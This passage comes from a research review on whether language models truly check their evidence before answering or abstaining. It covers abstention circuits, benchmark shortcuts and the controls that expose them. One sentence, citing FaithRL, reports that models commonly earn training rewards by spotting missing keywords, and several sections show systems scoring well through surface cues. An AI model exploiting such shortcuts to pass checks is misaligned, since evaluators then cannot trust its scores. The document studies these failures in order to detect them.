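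A component counts as promoting answers if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. A median of 5.2% of a model's components met one of these conditions, a group Nguyen and colleagues call the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The answer-promoting components tended to be in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a preference for answering builds up early, and that the later push toward abstention is often too weak to reverse it.

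To test this, they multiplied the output of each type of component by 3.

| Components amplified | Unanswerable: prefers to answer (%) | Answerable: prefers to abstain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7 | 41.5 |
| Answer-promoting | 41.8 | 21.0 |

These results are good evidence that the components influence the decision. But amplifying them shifted decisions on answerable and unanswerable questions the same way, as adding Lavi and colleagues' direction did, so it reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

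The results of removing components fit the explanation less well. When the abstention-promoting components were removed, 17.1% of all decisions changed from abstaining to answering, and 7.8% changed the other way. Removing the answer-promoting components should have made the models abstain more, but 31.7% of decisions changed to answering and only 3.4% to abstaining. The average AUROC of Δ also fell by 0.17, so these components seem to help the models distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

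This result is possible because the researchers classify components by whether they raise Δ more for answerable or unanswerable questions, not by whether they favour answering overall. The claim that models answer because a late correction is too weak is therefore still a hypothesis, although the experiments show that a small set of components affects the choice.

A small neural network trained on the components' contributions classified 81.4% of questions correctly as answerable or unanswerable, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and reduced false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Its accuracy was highest on KUQ, at 92.3%, and lower on the two datasets with passages, at 74.5% on SQuAD 2.0 and 77.4% on MuSiQue. Like the gates, the network learned from questions already labelled as answerable or unanswerable.

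## Do good scores on constructed questions show that a model checks its evidence?

Most of the studies so far tested models on constructed negatives. Constructing one changes more than whether the context answers the question, and a model may respond to those other changes. In the *Grey Harbour* example, the main words of the question are "author," "Grey," "Harbour" and "born." The table shows how many of them remain in the context after each edit to passages A, B and C.

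| Edit | Passages left | Question words left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Remove B | 2 | 2 |
| Remove A | 2 | 1 |
| Remove A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Replace "Ida Venn" with "Nora Lind" in B | 3 | 3 |

A program that abstains when it finds fewer than three of these words would handle every deletion correctly without checking who wrote the book or where that person was born. According to *FaithRL* (2026), models commonly earn rewards in training this way, by noticing that relevant keywords are missing.

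Replacing the name doesn't change the word count, but the new name may look odd, especially in a real passage about a well-known writer, where it would clash with the surrounding dates and places.

### How easy the edits are to detect

Han and colleagues tested whether a classifier could distinguish original MuSiQue contexts from edited ones using only surface features, such as the length of the context and the words it shares with the question. When they removed all the supporting passages, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.959, meaning that it ranked the original above its own edited version in about 96% of pairs. The AUC was 0.922 when they removed one step and 0.568, close to guessing, when they replaced the linking name.

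A model could therefore do very well on deletion tests by using surface features alone. Word overlap might explain why a model trained with Regime Boundary Alignment abstained when all the support was missing but usually answered when one supporting document remained. The distractors also share words with the question, which makes overlap a less reliable cue, but only a surface-feature baseline could rule out this explanation.

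### Separating the edit from the broken link

Replacing the linking name makes those surface features almost useless, but it introduces an odd name. Han and colleagues compare three versions of each context to find out whether a system responds to the edit or to the broken link between the passages.

| Version | Passage A | Passage B | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ida Venn wrote *Grey Harbour* | Ida Venn was born in Bergen | Yes |
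| Consistent replacement | Nora Lind wrote *Grey Harbour* | Nora Lind was born in Bergen | Yes |
| Broken replacement | Ida Venn wrote *Grey Harbour* | Nora Lind was born in Bergen | No |

The system gives each version a score for how sufficient the evidence is. The ordinary test score is the share of questions for which the original scores higher than the broken version. Two further comparisons separate the possible reasons:

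chain effect = (share of questions where consistent scores above broken) − 0.5

edit effect = (share of questions where original scores above consistent) − 0.5

A tie counts as half. Both effects range from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means the system does not distinguish the two versions. The chain effect compares two edited contexts, only one of which answers the question. The edit effect compares two contexts that both answer it, only one of which has been edited. A system that always detected the broken link and ignored the edits would have a chain effect of 0.5 and an edit effect of 0.

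Suppose a system gives these scores for four questions.

| Question | Original | Consistent | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The original scores higher than the broken version on all four questions, so the ordinary score is 1. The consistent version scores higher than the broken one on three of the four, so the chain effect is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The original scores higher than the consistent version on all four, so the edit effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This system lowers its score after every edit, including edits that leave the question answerable.

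### What the three versions revealed

Han and colleagues built eight systems from one language model, Qwen3.8 27B. They trained seven of them to distinguish original from broken contexts in MuSiQue. The eighth, the untrained judge, was the unmodified model, which they asked whether the passages were sufficient. The table shows three: a readout from the hidden state at one layer, a judge fine-tuned with LoRA, and the untrained judge.

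| Dataset and system | Ordinary score | Chain effect | Edit effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, readout | 0.968 | −0.025 | 0.438 |
| MuSiQue, fine-tuned judge | 0.994 | 0.395 | 0.438 |
| MuSiQue, untrained judge | 0.889 | 0.312 | 0.102 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, readout | 0.993 | 0.303 | 0.381 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, fine-tuned judge | 0.997 | 0.466 | 0.446 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, untrained judge | 0.905 | 0.327 | 0.164 |
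| HotpotQA, readout | 0.995 | 0.192 | 0.432 |
| HotpotQA, fine-tuned judge | 0.998 | 0.456 | 0.474 |
| HotpotQA, untrained judge | 0.969 | 0.321 | 0.303 |

On MuSiQue, the readout had a nearly perfect ordinary score but no chain effect, so it was apparently detecting edits. This may be because all of the broken contexts in its training data contained an edit and none of the intact ones did, so a system could fit the data by treating any edited context as insufficient.

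The untrained judge had the lowest ordinary score on MuSiQue but responded more to the broken link than to the edit. Replacing real names with invented ones reduced its edit effect from 0.102 to 0, so its small response to edits may have come from conflicts with facts it had already learned about real people.

Before collecting more scores, Han and colleagues predicted that the trained systems would respond more to the edit and that the untrained judge would respond more to the broken link. Both predictions held on 122 further MuSiQue pairs. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the prediction about the judge held, but most of the trained systems responded slightly more to the broken link.

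Neither prediction fully held on HotpotQA. Five of the six trained systems covered by the prediction still responded more to the edit, but the sixth showed no clear difference. For the untrained judge, the difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance, but three of four other untrained models responded more to the broken link. The HotpotQA results deserve the most weight because they come from 2,276 pairs with no documents in common. Many pairs in the earlier tests shared documents, which makes those results less certain.

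The comparison is also unfair to systems that react to edits, because the consistent version has two edited passages and the broken version has only one. Such a system may score the consistent version lower even if it detects the broken link. Han and colleagues made a broken version with two edits to correct for this. For example, passage A might name Kari Moe as the author while passage B gives Nora Lind's birthplace. On the 122 MuSiQue pairs, the readout's chain effect rose from −0.205 to 0.180. On HotpotQA, matching the number of edits removed most of the gap between the two effects for the trained systems. The readouts may therefore have been better at detecting broken links than the first comparison suggested.

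### A near-perfect score without connecting the passages

Han and colleagues also tested how well a program could do without connecting the passages. The program used Llama 3.1 8B to calculate the probability of each passage's text separately. On 2,214 HotpotQA pairs, it distinguished the original from the broken version with an AUC of 0.997, because replacing a name makes a passage less probable.

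Three other language models could also detect the edits. When asked whether a single passage read naturally, they gave "yes" an average probability 0.50 to 0.60 lower for edited passages than for their originals.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the surface classifier's AUC of 0.568 on the same kind of edit. That classifier used features that a new name hardly changes, such as length and word overlap with the question, and the datasets differed. A weak result from one shortcut also doesn't show that a test has no others. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with pairs of sentences. They added one code word to each sentence so that only the combination of the two words revealed the label. A classifier that saw one sentence could only guess, while one that saw both could get every label right without understanding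 either.

They found a milder version of the problem in SNLI, a real dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was 70.1% accurate. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although a single noun rarely gives a person a reason to choose a label.

Simple word counts can be enough to predict the labels of constructed examples. Zhang and colleagues added either a relevant or an irrelevant sentence to short scenarios. A classifier that used only the individual words of the context, without the question, was more than 98.9% accurate, slightly better than the hidden-state readouts.

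### Cancelling out the edits

To cancel out the oddness of individual passages, Han and colleagues used two replacement names in every combination.

| | Passage B is about Nora Lind | Passage B is about Kari Moe |
|---|---|---|
| Passage A names Nora Lind | Link intact | Link broken |
| Passage A names Kari Moe | Link broken | Link intact |

Each edited passage appears once in an intact context and once in a broken one. The researchers compared each intact context with each broken one, averaged the four win rates and subtracted 0.5. A program that scores the passages separately and adds up the scores must get exactly 0, and the program with the AUC of 0.997 did. The six trained systems and five untrained judges in this test scored between 0.308 and 0.484 out of a possible 0.5, so they were sensitive to the combination of passages and not only to each passage on its own.

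However, a program that only checked whether the two names matched got the full 0.5. Matching names is only part of checking the evidence. If passage A said that Nora Lind had reviewed *Grey Harbour*, the names would still match, but the passages would no longer establish where the author was born.

When two contexts were both broken, all 11 systems still tended to give a lower score to the one with more edited passages.

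### The comparison that cannot be made

Han and colleagues could not include a version of the context with a broken link and no edit, because breaking the link requires changing the text. Their chain effect therefore measures how a system responds to a broken link in text that already contains an edit. The response might be stronger or weaker in ordinary text, and the experiment cannot measure the difference. It also cannot show how much of the ordinary score is due to the link and how much to the edit.

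Deleting a passage doesn't solve the problem, because it lowers the word overlap. A real search that misses passage B would produce an unedited context without the answer. But contexts from failed and successful searches usually differ in other ways, and someone would have to check which ones answer the question.

The HotpotQA pairs and the trained systems are not public, so other researchers cannot repeat those tests exactly. But they can rerun the untrained judges on the MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA pairs.

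### Testing on a different benchmark

A model that checks its evidence should also do well on examples constructed in a different way. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested this with a system that takes a question, a proposed answer and several passages, and predicts whether the passages support the answer, refute it or are insufficient. A classifier scores each passage separately. A logistic regression then combines the scores, using features such as the strongest support and the amount of disagreement between passages.

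The researchers made 4,026 examples from HotpotQA. Some had all the evidence, some had part of it, and some had only related or irrelevant passages. In the rest, the evidence was intact but the proposed answer was wrong. SURE-RAG trained on these kinds of examples, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, received only instructions.

| Test | Measure | SURE-RAG | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed from HotpotQA | Average F1 over the three labels | 0.895 | 0.728 |
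| HaluBench | F1 for detecting unsupported answers | 0.334 | 0.739 |

On HaluBench, a benchmark of supported and unsupported answers, the ranking reversed. GPT-4o correctly judged 291 answers that SURE-RAG got wrong, while the reverse was true for only 113. In four of HaluBench's six parts, half the answers are unsupported. On a sample with that proportion, calling every answer unsupported would give an F1 of 0.67, twice SURE-RAG's score and not far below GPT-4o's.

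Qiu and colleagues describe this as a contrast between controlled tests and natural hallucinations, but most of the errors in HaluBench are not natural. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o wrote the unsupported answers in four of the six parts by slightly altering correct ones. A fifth part comes from a dataset whose makers prompted a language model to produce false answers. Only the sixth, with 160 unsupported answers out of 900, contains errors that models made without being asked to. SURE-RAG's failure to transfer was therefore mainly between different kinds of constructed error. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in detecting its own changes.

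The HotpotQA examples also contained shortcuts. A classifier that used only word overlap had an average F1 of 0.610, about two-thirds of SURE-RAG's score. SURE-RAG also used retrieval scores that came from how the researchers built the examples. Without these, its F1 fell from 0.895 to 0.837. In an earlier version made from scientific claims, word overlap alone scored higher than SURE-RAG, so the researchers kept that version only as a warning.

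SURE-RAG did pass a stricter check, in which it always gave the same answer to the same question a higher probability of being supported with the full evidence than with partial evidence. But the full evidence may share more words with the question, so this check doesn't rule out the overlap shortcut.

### Training on one kind of missing evidence

In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, a separate study of fact verification, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained models to decide whether a text supports a scientific claim, refutes it, or gives too little information. They varied only how they made the training examples with insufficient evidence. They then tested the models on 54 cases in which the evidence was related to the claim but two people had agreed that it was insufficient.

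| Insufficient evidence in training | Hard cases recognised (%) |
|---|---|
| A fixed marker for "no evidence" | 0.0 |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6 |
| Related passages found by keyword search | 69.1 |
| Mixture of five constructions | 91.5 |

The model trained on the fixed marker had a perfect F1 when the test used the same marker. On related evidence, it never predicted "too little information." The result was the same for two other models and in all five training runs of each model. Training on the mixture worked best, but the mixture included the same kinds of related evidence as the hard cases, so this result doesn't show that the model would recognise a new kind.

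Training can also remove an ability a model already had. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B recognised 96.3% of the hard cases, partly because it chose "too little information" too often. After training with the fixed marker, it recognised 1.1%.

### Questions written by people transfer poorly too

Models trained on questions written by people can also transfer poorly. In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions. They then tested it on much simpler questions about single sentences, which asked when or where an event happened. People checked all of the new questions.

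An unanswerable question was easy if the sentence contained no candidate answer. For example, "He was arrested for his crimes" mentions no time that could answer "When was the arrest?" A question was hard if the sentence contained something of the right type that didn't answer it, such as a trip to Mexico when the question asks where someone lost an election. The figures for unanswerable questions are abstention rates.

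| Training | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | New, easy unanswerable | New, hard unanswerable | New, answerable (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.4 | 28.5 | 20.8 | 62.4 |
| MNLI, then SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 46.4 | 71.7 |

The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on 78.4% of that dataset's unanswerable questions but on 28.5% of the easy new ones. Since the new sentences were short, the model had probably learned patterns specific to SQuAD 2.0 rather than a general way to detect that an answer is missing.

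Training first on MNLI helped a great deal. In this dataset, people labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The third case resembles a question whose answer is missing from the text. When Sulem and colleagues trained the model only to separate contradictions from everything else, its abstention rate on the easy questions rose to 47.2%, well short of 75.6%.

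These results come from BERT, and a current model might do better. SQuAD 2.0 also transferred much better to the on-topic passages that Abdumalikov and colleagues used. How well human-written questions transfer therefore seems to depend on the model and the new test. A developer who pays for annotated unanswerable examples would still have to test the model on other data.

### Why constructed tests are still useful

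A failure on a constructed test is easier to interpret than a success. If a model answers "Oslo" from passages A and C, and the question is correctly labeled as unanswerable from those passages, the answer is unsupported, however obvious the deletion was. Constructed tests have shown, for example, that models often ignore partial gaps in the evidence, even after training to abstain. A correct abstention is harder to interpret because the model could have checked the evidence or just noticed the edit.

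*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) measures how often models answer without combining facts, for example by picking the only birthplace in the text. For a question with two supporting facts, a program makes two contexts, each missing one of the facts. The model answers from each context, and the program keeps the answer with the higher confidence. If that answer is right, the model did not need to see the two facts together. XLNet, a leading model at the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points of this required both facts in the same context.

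The researchers then turned the same contexts into a stricter test. To get credit for a question, a model had to answer it from the full context and recognise that each partial context was insufficient. When models were trained and tested on this version, the F1 they could reach without combining facts fell by 19 points. The program needed HotpotQA's supporting-fact labels, but no annotated unanswerable questions.

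A matched control can also make a success more informative by ruling out one explanation for it. Lei and Liu did this with text from LLMLingua-2, the compressor that drops individual words. They removed the supporting words that had survived compression from one version and the same number of unrelated words from the other. They then filled the gaps with words the compressor had dropped, so both versions had exactly the same length and a detector could not succeed by measuring how much text was missing.

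### Controls that a careful study should report

No single control can show that a model checks its evidence, because each addresses only some of the other explanations for a good score. The table combines recommendations from Qiu and colleagues and from Han and colleagues with controls from the other experiments.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Classify examples from the question alone, and from length and word overlap | The wording or length gives away the label |
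| Score each passage separately with a language model | The edited text looks unnatural |
| Remove an equal amount of irrelevant text | The model reacts to any deletion |
| Include edited contexts that still answer the question, with equal numbers of edits | The model treats every edit as missing evidence |
| Ask the questions without any context | The model remembers the answer |
| Replace real names with invented ones | The edit conflicts with the model's knowledge |
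| Test on constructions that were not in the training data, including partial evidence | The model has learned to recognise one kind of edit |
| Keep questions that share documents in the same part of the data | The model has seen the test documents in training |
| Report false abstentions on intact contexts | The model abstains too readily |
| Have people check a random sample of labels | The context still answers some "unanswerable" questions |

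Qiu and colleagues also recommend reporting a separate score for each construction, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

Most of these controls need no annotated unanswerable examples. The human check does, but its sample can be fairly small. If 10% of the labels are false, a random sample of 100 will usually contain between 4 and 16 false ones. That estimate is rough, but it is enough to distinguish a dataset with 10% false labels from one with 35%, the rate among questions from Zhu and colleagues' generator.
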